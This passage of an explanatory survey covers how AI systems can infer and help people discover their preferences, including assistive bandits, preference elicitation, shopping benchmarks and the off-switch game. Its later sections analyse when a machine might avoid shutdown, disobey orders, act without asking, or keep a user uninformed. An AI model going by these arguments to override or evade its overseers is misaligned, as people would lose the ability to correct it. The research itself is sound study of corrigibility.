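| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Expert who slips | +1.46 | +1.46 |

The ε-greedy learner gained 2.13 from an assistant with the right model of it, but lost 3.95, about a tenth of the best possible total, with one that modeled it as an expert. An assistant with the right model cut the win-stay-lose-shift learner's regret to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. The Gittins-index learner lost a little even when the assistant had the right model, because it had almost nothing to gain and the training produced imperfect assistants.

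An assistant sometimes needs to know how a person learns, not just that they are learning. The ε-greedy learner lost reward with every assistant that had the wrong model of how it learned, including those trained for other kinds of learner. But the assistant trained for the ε-greedy learner helped all the learners except the nearly optimal one, so it is a reasonable first guess for a developer who doesn't know how someone learns.

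Using the wrong model of the learner also leads to bad inferences when the system only watches. An observer that treated the learner as an expert had a worse estimate of the options' true values after five choices than before seeing any. This happened with ε-greedy, Thompson-sampling and upper-credible-limit learners.

In another version of the problem, the system moves first and either picks an option itself or lets the person choose. It learns about her only when she chooses. The assistant trained for the ε-greedy learner developed a pattern that Chan and colleagues call explore, observe, exploit. It first picked the options evenly so that the learner could see what each was like. It then let the learner choose, observed which option she chose, and picked that option itself for the remaining rounds. The assistant trained for an expert skipped the first stage because an expert already knows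 what the options are like.

The learners were short programs, not real people, and each assistant with the right model had trained on the exact strategy its learner used. Nobody knows exactly what strategy a person uses to choose her lunch. The model also assumes that an option's average reward never changes, though a person may enjoy noodles more after a week of soup. The simulations show that an assistant with a wrong human model can do harm when it tries to help, but the 2.13 and the 3.95 are not estimates of what would happen to people.

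In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated a person with the biases that prospect theory describes, which is a little closer to real behavior. Their system also had more information, because it could see which kind of result each choice produced, though not how much the person valued it. When the riskier option was better, assistance raised the biased learner's average total from 81.98 to 84.12, compared with 100.44 for an unbiased learner. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safer option was better, the bias had been helping the learner, and correcting it lowered the total from 161.41 to 159.18.

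### What an observer can learn from a learner

Many systems, such as video apps, record whether someone accepted a recommendation but seldom how much she enjoyed it. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who is still learning what she likes and rejects an item only when her experience shows that another is clearly better. Her rejections are therefore more informative than her acceptances, but they mean little until she has tried enough items. Yao and colleagues propose first building up her experience and only then eliminating the items she rejects.

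This method provably finds the best item, but it takes much longer to become certain than it would if the system could see her enjoyment. If the system could see it, cutting the chance of error from 10 percent to 1 percent would roughly double the number of recommendations needed. When the system sees only whether she accepts, the same reduction multiplies the number by about ten.

Watching someone learn also has an advantage, because the way her choices change is evidence of what she wants. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, imagine two buttons that each deliver an apple or a banana. Suppose both buttons deliver either fruit half the time. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer one button, so an observer can't infer her taste in fruit from her choices. But a learner who gets an apple from the first button may wrongly think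 that button is more likely to deliver apples. She will tend to press it again if she prefers apples and switch if she prefers bananas, so her next choice is evidence of which fruit she likes.

Watching someone learn helps an observer infer what she wants only if the observer recognizes that she is learning. Giles and Chan simulated learners crossing a small grid with two prizes, which had 25 possible combinations of values. An observer who assumed that the learner had finished learning gave the true combination a probability of 4 percent at the start and barely more after 181 journeys. Observers with a rough model of the learning did much better. When one setting of the learner's method was 0.5, observers who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 gave the true combination a probability of at least 20 percent. This is more encouraging than the results for the ε-greedy learner, but these observers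 assumed the right kind of learning method and were wrong only about a setting within it.

The timing of a learner's choices can show how much better one option is than another. Suppose Harriet alternates between two lunches and drops the worse one when its average trails by more than 2/√n after n tries of each. If she drops it after 16 tries, the gap is about 0.5, and if she takes 100 tries, it is about 0.2. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) proves that an observer who knows a learner's rule can recover the rewards this way for two common families of rules. The estimate can be more precise if Harriet explores more, but to halve the smallest error that any method can guarantee, she has to try the worse lunch about four times as often, which adds to her regret.

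The observer learns much less if the person's rule for choosing doesn't respond to results along the way. Guo and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses at random for a fixed period and then commits to whatever did best. The observer can eventually tell from her choices which option did best, but not by how much.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner*, by Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), has the more modest goal of recovering what the learner currently believes about the options, even if those beliefs are wrong. After her one bad lunch, Harriet believes that noodles are worth nothing, and that belief explains her next suggestion better than their true value of 0.8 does.

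An observer can recover Harriet's beliefs this way only while she is still exploring. The Boltzmann formula shows why, although Petriconi and colleagues use a different family of rules. With β at 1, an observer who thinks Harriet chooses an option 50 percent of the time when the true figure is 49 percent will misjudge the gap in utility by 0.04. Mistaking 1 percent for 2 percent produces an error of 0.7. Once she has settled on one lunch, small errors in estimating how often she chooses the others therefore make the inferred beliefs unreliable. The method has so far worked only on simulated data.

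### What can be proved about learners in general

Most of these results depend on knowing the learner's strategy fairly well. In their May 2026 paper, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer from weaker assumptions. They study bandits and longer tasks in which each choice changes the situation, using two models of the learner.

A no-regret learner is anyone whose average regret per round falls towards zero, by whatever method. An observer can identify such a learner's best option simply by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total regret from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's own. So if a viewer's regret totals 100 over 10,000 films while she discovers that she likes thrillers, a recommender that copies her last choice has a total regret of at most 101. Because the recommender only copies her, this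 guarantee doesn't show that it can help her discover her tastes faster.

The observer can't recover the rest of her preferences. Suppose she chooses a thriller every time, from the first film on. Thrillers may be worth 1 to her and everything else 0, or she may enjoy all genres equally. She has no regret in either case, so no method can tell the two cases apart, however many films she chooses. The difference matters once there are no thrillers left. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that knowing only the best action may have little practical use, because a system often needs preferences that apply in a new situation.

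Their second model is a Boltzmann-rational learner whose estimates of the options approach the truth over time. Because β stays fixed, she keeps choosing every genre now and then, and an observer can infer how she values each one from how often she picks it. If she picks thrillers 665 times in a thousand, comedies 245 times and documentaries 90 times, and β is 1, then thrillers are worth about 1 more to her than comedies, and comedies about 1 more than documentaries. Her early choices distort the counts, but they matter less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the learner's own does so quickly enough.

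This works only if the observer knows β. If β were really 2, the same frequencies would mean gaps of only 0.5. The bound also applies only after she has tried every option at least once, which could take a long time in a large film library.

They conjecture, separately for bandits and for longer tasks, that some method can predict a Boltzmann learner's eventual choice probabilities with a total error that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. They prove that any method with a small enough error of this kind would also find the learner's best option. They also leave open how much more an observer could learn by choosing on the learner's behalf, as the assistant does in the assistive bandit.

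### Why behavior alone cannot separate preferences from errors

All these results assume something about how the learner chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which is the process, including all her biases, that turns her wants into behavior. A system can observe only the behavior. To make its task as easy as possible, they suppose that it already knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

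Suppose Harriet always takes an apple when she could have durian. Here are three explanations:

- She prefers apples, and she chooses what she prefers.
- She prefers durian, and she always chooses what she likes least.
- She has no preference, and she takes apples automatically.

All three predict the same behavior, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann show more generally that, for any behavior and any set of preferences, some planner leads from those preferences to that behavior. Seeing someone act in enough different environments resolves other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one, because each explanation already accounts for behavior in every environment.

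The second explanation sounds absurd, but it is almost as simple as the first, so the obvious remedy of preferring the simplest account that fits does little to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the preferences and the planner. A programmer could turn the program for the first explanation into one for the second by adding two minus signs, one to reverse what Harriet wants and one to reverse how she chooses.

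The third explanation needs little more than a description of her behavior, which every explanation has to contain in some form. A realistic explanation would also have to state how strongly each of her biases acts, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she would pay for a keyboard. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore tends to favor those in which she wants nothing, or in which she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. This part of the argument is less secure than the rest, because Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal reasons for thinking that a realistic explanation must be longer, and because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

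Their example is a poker player with a strong hand who decides to call Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is stronger. The two motives give exactly opposite values to winning, but both lead her to call.

We would normally settle the matter by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand. If she still calls with the better hand, she presumably wants the money. But to infer this, we have to assume something about her planner, namely that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

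### Assumptions that help

Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions normative assumptions, because they specify what counts as choosing well. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is acting irrationally.

Two fairly weak assumptions each rule out the possibility that Harriet always takes what she likes least. One is that she chooses better options more often than worse ones. The other is that she is a no-regret learner, because if she always took what she liked least, her regret would grow with every apple. But someone who doesn't care which fruit she eats has no regret whatever she does, so the third explanation remains possible. The same gap prevents an observer from recovering the full preferences of the viewer who watches only thrillers.

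Stronger assumptions specify which errors people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, for example, modeled false beliefs and temptation together with preferences. Such assumptions can separate more explanations of behavior, but they mislead the system if they specify the wrong errors. Even the right assumption may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that when people give extra weight to immediate rewards, as hyperbolic discounters do, their behavior doesn't contain enough information to determine which course of action would be best by their own preferences.

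Asking Harriet what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behavior. The system has to assume that she usually knows what she wants and tells the truth about it. That assumption is often reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Another source of evidence is how a person reaches her decision. If we could see that the poker player estimated her chances from the cards and called because her chances were above one half, we would know she wanted to win. If she estimated them from Bob's manner and called because they were below one half, we would know she wanted to lose. If the player were a computer program, we could read this from its code, provided the labels meant what they seemed to mean. With a person, we would first have to find out which brain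 activity represented her chance of winning.

Some human models can still be tested despite the theorem. An expert's choice frequencies stay the same from the first round to the last, while a learner's change as results come in, so a developer could have seen from the record of suggestions that the ε-greedy learner was not an expert. Ignorance is often testable too. If Harriet refuses durian only because she has never tasted it, she should start asking for it after a slice that she enjoys. If she refuses it again, the system still needs an assumption about how she chooses to conclude that she disliked it, because she would also refuse it if she liked it but always chose what she liked least.

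## Ways a system can help people find out what they want

A system that can offer Harriet a slice of durian can help her find out what she wants. It can then learn from her later choices, so it doesn't have to infer her taste from refusals alone.

The right kind of help depends on why a person's preference is unclear. If she knows her preference but hasn't mentioned it, the system can ask. If she lacks experience, she needs an example or a trial, and if she lacks facts, she needs an explanation. If working out the consequences would take her too long, the system can do it for her.

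Suppose Harriet is buying her first pair of hiking boots. She knows her size and her budget, so the system can ask about those. She doesn't know whether she would like stiff boots or flexible ones, and has to walk around in both to find out. She has never heard of lugs, the ridges on the sole, so someone has to explain that deep ones grip better in mud. She also hasn't worked out whether a $240 pair that lasts 1,200 miles is a better buy than a $130 pair that lasts 500. The system can tell her that the first pair costs 20 cents a mile and the second 26.

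The wrong kind of help can lead a shopper to choose boots that don't suit her. If the system asks how deep she wants the lugs, she may say "shallow" because deep ones sound heavy, and the system will then rule out every boot that suits the muddy paths near her home. She won't learn how a stiff boot feels from an explanation of ankle support, and she can't find out how a sole grips wet clay or how many miles it will last by walking around the shop for ten minutes.

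### Choosing which question to ask

Even when Harriet can answer, the system shouldn't ask her everything. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, values a question by how much its answer can be expected to improve the final decision:

value of a question = sum over every answer r of P(r) × (expected utility of the best option after hearing r) − expected utility of the best option now

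The concept of value of information applies to facts about a person's own preferences. A question about them is worth asking if its value outweighs its drawbacks, including the effort of answering it.

Suppose the system has to recommend either a light boot or a sturdy one, and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Harriet prefers light boots. If she does, the light boot is worth 10 to her and the sturdy one 4. If she doesn't, the light boot is worth 0 and the sturdy one 8. Without asking, the system should recommend the light boot, which has an expected utility of 6, against 5.6 for the sturdy one. If it asks which kind she prefers, and she always answers correctly, it can expect

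0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2

so the question is worth 3.2. Asking about her favorite color is worth nothing if both boots come in the same colors, because no answer would change the recommendation.

These averages make sense only if the system can compare utilities across the tastes Harriet might have. Making that comparison was also a problem with the new fruit. Boutilier (2003) examines when such averages lead to sensible decisions.

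People sometimes give wrong answers, and Boutilier's 2002 model allows for this with a fixed error rate. If Harriet is right 80 percent of the time, the question is worth 1.84 instead of 3.2. But the model still assumes that she has a fixed utility function. *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (Carenini and Poole, 2002) pointed AI researchers to studies showing that human decision making is "inherently adaptive and constructive".

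### When the person cannot answer

Suppose Harriet has never worn hiking boots and picks an answer at random to be polite. Her answer carries no information about which boot suits her, but a system that expects her to be right 80 percent of the time will act on it. Half the time she says "light" and gets a boot with an expected utility of 6, and half the time she says "sturdy" and gets one with an expected utility of 5.6. The average is 5.8, so she would have been better off if the system had given her the light boot without asking.

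Borrowing both pairs for an afternoon walk would help. Suppose the time and trouble of doing this reduce utility by 1, and answering the question reduces it by 0.5. If she can answer correctly after the walk, the two steps together are worth 3.2 − 1.5 = 1.7. But a system that values one step at a time will take neither, because the walk alone gives it no information, and she would have to guess if it asked her without the walk.

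Boutilier shows that one-step methods can fail in this way when only a sequence of questions would change the decision, so his method plans ahead. However, his plans contain only questions, which don't change the person's utilities. To work out that lending Harriet the boots could help, a system would also have to track how well she knows her own tastes. It should at least let her answer "I don't know" and respond by trying something other than a question.

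### Search, experience and credence features

Economists sort the features of products by what a buyer needs in order to judge them. Phillip Nelson distinguished search features from experience features in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence features in 1973. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, use these categories to describe what a person needs in order to form a preference:

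| Type of feature | Example | What helps her form a preference | Her uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The price of a boot | A question, an example or an explanation | None |
| Experience | How stiff it feels | An example | Experiential |
| Credence | The depth of its lugs | An explanation | Informational |

The scheme has no category for computational uncertainty, so it leaves out features like the price per mile.

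Saracay and colleagues build these categories into COPREF, a model of a shopper who doesn't yet know everything she wants. The shopper has a target item, such as a particular sweater, and her preferences match its features. At first she is aware of only a few of them. She becomes aware of another when an assistant mentions the feature in a way that suits that type of feature. If the assistant only asks her about an experience or credence feature, she can't answer and learns nothing.

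To check that real people resemble this shopper, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants to imagine buying a sweater. Each participant answered questions about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. Anyone who was unsure could ask for examples or a technical explanation, and then had another chance to state a preference.

Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. Just over half asked for only one kind of help, either examples or explanations, and the others asked for both. People went on to state a preference 85 percent of the time after asking for examples, and 75 percent of the time after asking for an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone, so a system can't rely on a fixed list of which features need explaining.

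The study is weaker evidence that each type of feature needs its own kind of help. Participants chose which help they received, so nobody knows whether an explanation would have worked as well for those who asked for examples. Saracay and colleagues also counted any written answer as a preference, so someone who had just seen three sweaters might have named one only to finish the task, as people name a price for a keyboard after seeing an irrelevant number.

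### A shopping test for AI assistants

COSHOP, the benchmark Saracay and colleagues built on this model, tests how well AI assistants help such shoppers. It covers clothes, films and books, with 100 simulated shoppers for each. Every shopper is based on a real customer, and the target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. A language model writes the shopper's messages using only the preferences she has formed so far.

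The assistant can talk to the shopper for up to five turns, asking at most 20 questions and showing at most ten items. It then searches the catalog and recommends five products, and the shopper picks one. The pair succeeds only if she picks the target, so the assistant has to find the item and teach her enough to recognize it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 percent of the time, averaged over the three catalogs, when it received the shopper's full list of preferences at the start. It succeeded 27.6 percent of the time when it had to talk to a shopper who was still forming her preferences. The highest success rate with such a shopper, among the five models tested and in any catalog, was GPT-5.2's 56 percent for clothes.

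The fall from 94.3 to 27.6 percent exaggerates the effect of the shopper's ignorance. A full list covers about 37 features for clothes and 88 for films and books, and even a shopper who knew all her preferences could hardly convey so many in five turns. Saracay and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison. When questions alone could bring out every preference, GPT-5.2 succeeded 57 percent of the time, against 27.7 percent when shoppers also needed examples and explanations, so the shopper's inability to answer questions roughly halved its success rate.

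The transcripts suggest why. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but gave almost no explanations, even though their instructions summarized the three types of feature. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked the shopper to confirm something she had already said. The models also tended to describe items by the features she had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent.

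The shopper in the model is easier to help than a real person. One suitable example or explanation is always enough for her to form a preference, and she never forgets or revises it. Her target is also fixed from the start, so she discovers preferences that the target already determines, although Saracay and colleagues write of "constructing" them.

The test is also harder or less realistic in other ways. A real shopper might be just as happy with a nearly identical sweater, but only the target counts as a success. The program that works out which features an assistant's questions refer to was right only 74 percent of the time. The test also uses purchases to infer which features a shopper understands. If she rarely buys red clothes and the target is red, it may treat color as something she needs explained, though she may already know how she feels about red.

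By late 2026 all five models were behind the best available. In October the benchmark's download page on PyPI, *Beyond expert users*, listed no results for newer models. *ACCORD* (2026), a separate benchmark, tested five other models, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found a similar weakness. Its simulated users form some preferences only when an assistant mentions the relevant feature. In the shopping tasks, the models scored 0.09 to 0.30 out of 1 on these preferences, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on firm preferences that the user already had and would state if asked. Instructing the models to consider what they didn't know about the user did not consistently help. These results don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

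### Giving people something to react to

Several groups of researchers have built interfaces that show people possibilities instead of asking them to describe what they want.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, trained writing assistants on simulated users whose wishes start out vague. Such a user may ask for a poem about an animal and realize only after seeing a draft about a dog that she wants a pet in it. The training rewarded an assistant for each new wish it helped the user discover. The best-trained versions learned to mix offering several options with refining a single draft. One untrained model did worse when the researchers only told it to help users discover their wishes, because it mostly asked questions the simulated users couldn't answer.

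They then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained assistant, 84 percent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the ordinary model and 72 percent for the one that had only received instructions. With about 25 people per group, those differences amount to about one person and three people, so the ratings are weak evidence that the training helped. The conversations support one of COPREF's assumptions, since people clearly reversed a preference in only four of the 75. But these were short writing sessions, and people may revise more important preferences more often.

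*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) studies people who are bored with their social media feed but can't say what they would rather see. Its system, Red-Rec, tells the user what her feed mostly contains and offers a few options to click, such as more travel posts or a surprise. In a study of 28 people, 14 used Red-Rec and 14 used the same AI model through an empty chat box. The Red-Rec group looked at an average of 7.4 of the 14 content categories, and the chat group looked at 4.1. Half of the chat group didn't open the chat in the first five minutes, and some of them later said they hadn't known what to say.

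Red-Rec showed people the new posts, so they could have looked at more categories without finding anything they liked. However, its users reported more pleasant surprises, with an average rating of 5.7 out of 7 compared with 4.3. Both researchers listed addresses at Xiaohongshu, the company whose posts they used.

Sliders are another way to offer possibilities. In *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), a language model writes 30 versions of a text, and the system turns the main differences between them into sliders with labels such as "formality" or "vividness". Sixteen people revised texts both with the sliders and by typing instructions. All of them said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the same changes. Their median rating of effort was 2 out of 7 with sliders and 6 with typing, but they felt about equally successful either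 way. Eleven of the 16 preferred the sliders, though that majority could easily be due to chance. The sliders clearly made revising easier, but they may not have produced texts that people liked better.

*Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts prompts inside the thing the user is judging. When someone asks for a trip planner, for example, the system generates one and adds marks where it offers alternatives or asks about a choice it made. Twelve participants saw 330 marks and acted on 139. They rated 169 of the preferences that came up and said that 63 percent of these had emerged when they saw the mark. Participants also found rough sketches easier to question than polished designs, which looked finished. A system may therefore get more honest reactions if it shows people early drafts.

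One participant said that without the alternatives, "I would probably have been satisfied and just used it". The marks may have helped this person find a better design, or they may have created dissatisfaction. People's own reports can't show which happened, and the difference matters if whoever chooses the options gains from steering people's preferences. A shopping assistant could show Harriet only examples that make an expensive boot look attractive, and she would still feel that she had discovered her own taste.

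### What makes a good trial

Reacting to an example is a small trial, and some preferences need a larger one. The best trials are low-stakes, easy to reverse and similar to the real thing. Eating one slice of durian, for example, meets all three criteria. Red-Rec's trials are low-stakes and easy to reverse, because it replaces only 20 to 30 percent of the posts in the feed at each refresh and the user can change direction.

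Trials of jobs and homes are less reliable, because what matters may take months to appear. If Alice spends a day at the mine, she will learn what coal dust feels like, but not how tired she would be after a year of working there. One cup of coffee would also mislead someone who needs ten to acquire the taste. Whoever arranges the trial can bias it too, for instance by inviting Alice on the one day when the machines are off. A system could help by choosing the trial that best tests what she is unsure about, such as a week of night shifts if the hours worry her most.

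Simulated trials work when the simulation includes the feature the person is unsure about. A picture of a sofa in Harriet's living room shows her whether it fits, but not whether it is comfortable. Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulations have the same limit.

Reports from people with tastes similar to the user's can also replace a trial, as other people's reports did in the speed-dating experiment. A system with data on many customers is well placed to find such people. It might tell Harriet that most hikers who returned the same shoes she did ended up preferring flexible boots. That is only a forecast, so she should try the boots on if she can.

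### Keeping options open

Being able to choose later is valuable to someone who expects to learn more about her preferences. Suppose Alice inherits a cottage and has to decide whether to sell it. Selling would be worth 6 to her. She thinks there is a 40 percent chance that she would love living there, in which case keeping it would be worth 10. Otherwise, keeping it would be worth 2. The expected utility of keeping it for good is 5.2, so a system that compared only these two plans would advise her to sell.

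But she can also live there for a year and then decide. If the year takes 0.5 in expense and inconvenience, she can expect

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 − 0.5 = 7.1

which is better than selling now. She can sell the cottage after the year, but she couldn't get it back after selling it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar point in 1974 about developing wild land that nobody could later restore. When a decision is irreversible and better information is on its way, comparing average outcomes makes acting immediately look better than it is.

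In 1979 the economist David Kreps studied how people value menus from which they will choose later. Someone sure of her tastes values a menu only for its best item, but someone unsure may prefer a longer menu to any single item on it. With the earlier fruit values, a menu with both fruits is worth 2 to her if she will know which she prefers by the time she orders, while the usual fruit alone is worth 0 and the new one alone −1.2.

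Kreps proved that anyone whose preferences between menus meet certain conditions acts as if she were unsure of her future tastes. A value-learning system can therefore use choices between menus as another kind of evidence. If Harriet pays extra for boots she can return, she may well be unsure whether she will like them, so the system shouldn't treat the purchase as proof that she will.

Keeping options open isn't always good. A man who avoids the donut shop because he knows he would give in to temptation would rather have fewer options. Waiting is also a waste if the person learns nothing from it. If Alice kept the cottage but never slept there, she would pay for the year and know no more about living in it.

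Parenthood has the same problem in a more serious form. Nobody can try parenthood for a year and then decide. Putting off the decision keeps both options open for a while, but people learn little about what being a parent is like by waiting, and they eventually lose the chance to have a biological child.

A system could help a woman with parts of the decision about whether to have a child. It could work out how a child would affect her savings, explain the medical facts, and find reports from parents who were like her beforehand, including some who regret having children. She could learn a little more by looking after a friend's baby for a weekend. But if becoming a parent would change her values, she would still have to decide whether to judge the choice by her current values or by the ones she would have afterwards.

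## When to defer to a person who may be wrong

After a system has asked its questions, explained the facts and offered a trial, a person may still choose something the system expects her to regret. The system then has to decide whether to go along with her. Researchers have mostly studied a simplified version of this decision, in which a person may want to switch a machine off and the machine can prevent it.

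### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever the goal is. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a machine would behave differently if it were trying to satisfy a person's preferences and was unsure what they were. Their robot is considering an action with utility U to the person. It doesn't know U, which may be positive or negative, and it has three choices:

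- It can act without consulting her, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and let her decide. This yields U if she approves and 0 if she switches the robot off.

Suppose she knows U and approves the action only if U is at least 0. Deferring to her then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never less than U, which acting would yield, and never less than 0, which switching off would yield. Since this holds for every possible U, it also holds on average:

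average of max(U, 0) ≥ the larger of (average of U) and 0

So deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because her decision then gives it information about the sign of U.

Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The expected value of acting without asking her is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she always judges correctly, the expected value of deferring to her is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the action whenever it would harm her.

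The proof assumes the robot is already trying to maximize her utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting a machine to do this is a difficult open problem.

### When the person makes mistakes

The proof also needs a person who knows what the action is worth to her. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad for her. Deferring is then worth

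0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the robot acted on its own best guess, it would be wrong 40 percent of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, it should defer only to someone who errs less often than it would.

If e is 0.45, deferring is worth 1.5, and acting without asking looks better. But if the robot can first inform her, at the expense of time and effort worth 1, and this lowers e to 0.2, then informing her and deferring is worth 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, more than either other option. A robot that considered only acting and deferring would overrule her when it should have informed her.

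Informing her works only if she makes mistakes because she lacks information. If she already has the facts but has never tried the thing, an explanation may leave e at 0.45. The robot would then have given up 1 without changing e, and the plan would be worth only 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person whose mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. She often blocks actions that would do her a little good, but hardly ever one that would do her a lot. If the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve, then

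gain from deferring = (variance of U) × (her responsiveness) − (size of the average U) × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

Her responsiveness is how much her probability of approving rises, on average, for each extra unit of utility. The gain from deferring is relative to whichever is better, acting or switching off. If she decided by tossing a coin, her responsiveness would be zero, and deferring to her about an action with an average value of 2 would lose 1.

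Their example of someone a machine should not defer to is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the child can't tell whether it is driving badly, so the car shouldn't give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics are enough to determine what the robot will do.

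Designers could make a robot defer more often by making it less sure of its estimates, but it would be less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Unnecessary uncertainty reduced the robot's value more when it had more actions to choose from.

Mistakes that come from false beliefs don't become rarer when more is at stake, unlike the errors the Boltzmann formula describes. Harriet turns down every offer of durian, so deferring to her is worth 0, the same as never offering it. If a system thought there was a 60 percent chance that durian was worth +10 to her and a 40 percent chance that it was worth −10, it would do better on average by serving her some without asking. In Russell's story, someone does roughly that by slipping durian into her fruit salad.

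### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

People also give machines orders, and a machine may have good reason to think an order doesn't reflect what the person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from all her orders so far, then does what it thinks is best. Suppose Harriet has told the robot to pack wool socks for each of nine wet hikes, then says "cotton" before the tenth. The obedient robot packs cotton, while the other may decide she misspoke and pack wool.

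If a robot's model of a person is right and each task is separate, inferring her preferences optimally never does worse on average than obeying her. A robot that does this behaves identically to an obedient one only if she always gives the best order. It gains only by disobeying, since when it follows an order it gets the same result as the obedient robot. If her orders are less reliable, the robot eventually has more to gain from disobeying some of them, but it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

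A robot that doesn't know everything Harriet cares about will disobey her too often. Suppose it thinks she chooses boots only by price and weight. The shop has a cheap light pair, an expensive heavy pair, and a third pair exactly halfway between them in price and weight. If her utility is a weighted sum of the two, the third pair can never be better than both of the others. So when she orders it because it has deep lugs, the robot treats the order as a mistake. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that were missing features could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots that considered irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still eventually gained as much as possible.

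Milli and colleagues propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulations, and checks whether it would have obeyed each one after inferring the person's preferences from that order alone. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it goes on obeying. They also recommend that the robot choose the preferences that make her orders most probable, ignoring its prior expectations. A robot that does this follows her first order whenever any other inferring robot would. It also makes the same choices if it is wrong about β, because changing β multiplies all its estimated utilities by the same amount. They advise aiming for robots that decide when to obey, but making today's robots err towards obedience.

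The person in their model knows her own preferences and makes only random mistakes. A machine that infers preferences this way can therefore correct the order for cotton socks, but not Harriet's false belief about durian.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files, and an assistant has some code that might do it. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

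| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user should refuse with version 1.0, where running it averages −1, and approve with version 2.0, where running it averages +2. The pair then earns 1 on average, but they can earn 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So the assistant sometimes does best by acting without asking the user, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

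The assistant can always defer without losing anything if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. In a version of the example with three operating systems, the assistant asks before running either kind of code when she can see only the first digit of her version number, but runs one kind without asking when she can see the whole number. Letting her see the whole number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3.

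Communication has a similar effect. If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can make it switch from always asking to almost never asking. In the file example, she can also infer from being asked that the code must be the newer kind. Some people won't make that inference. Garber and colleagues show that giving such people more information can make the results worse, so an assistant could have a reason to keep them uninformed.

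This model suits informational uncertainty, because each side has facts that the other could use. It suits experiential uncertainty less well. If Harriet has never tasted durian, she has no private knowledge of how it tastes to her, and asking her gives neither her nor the system that knowledge.

### How little doubt it takes

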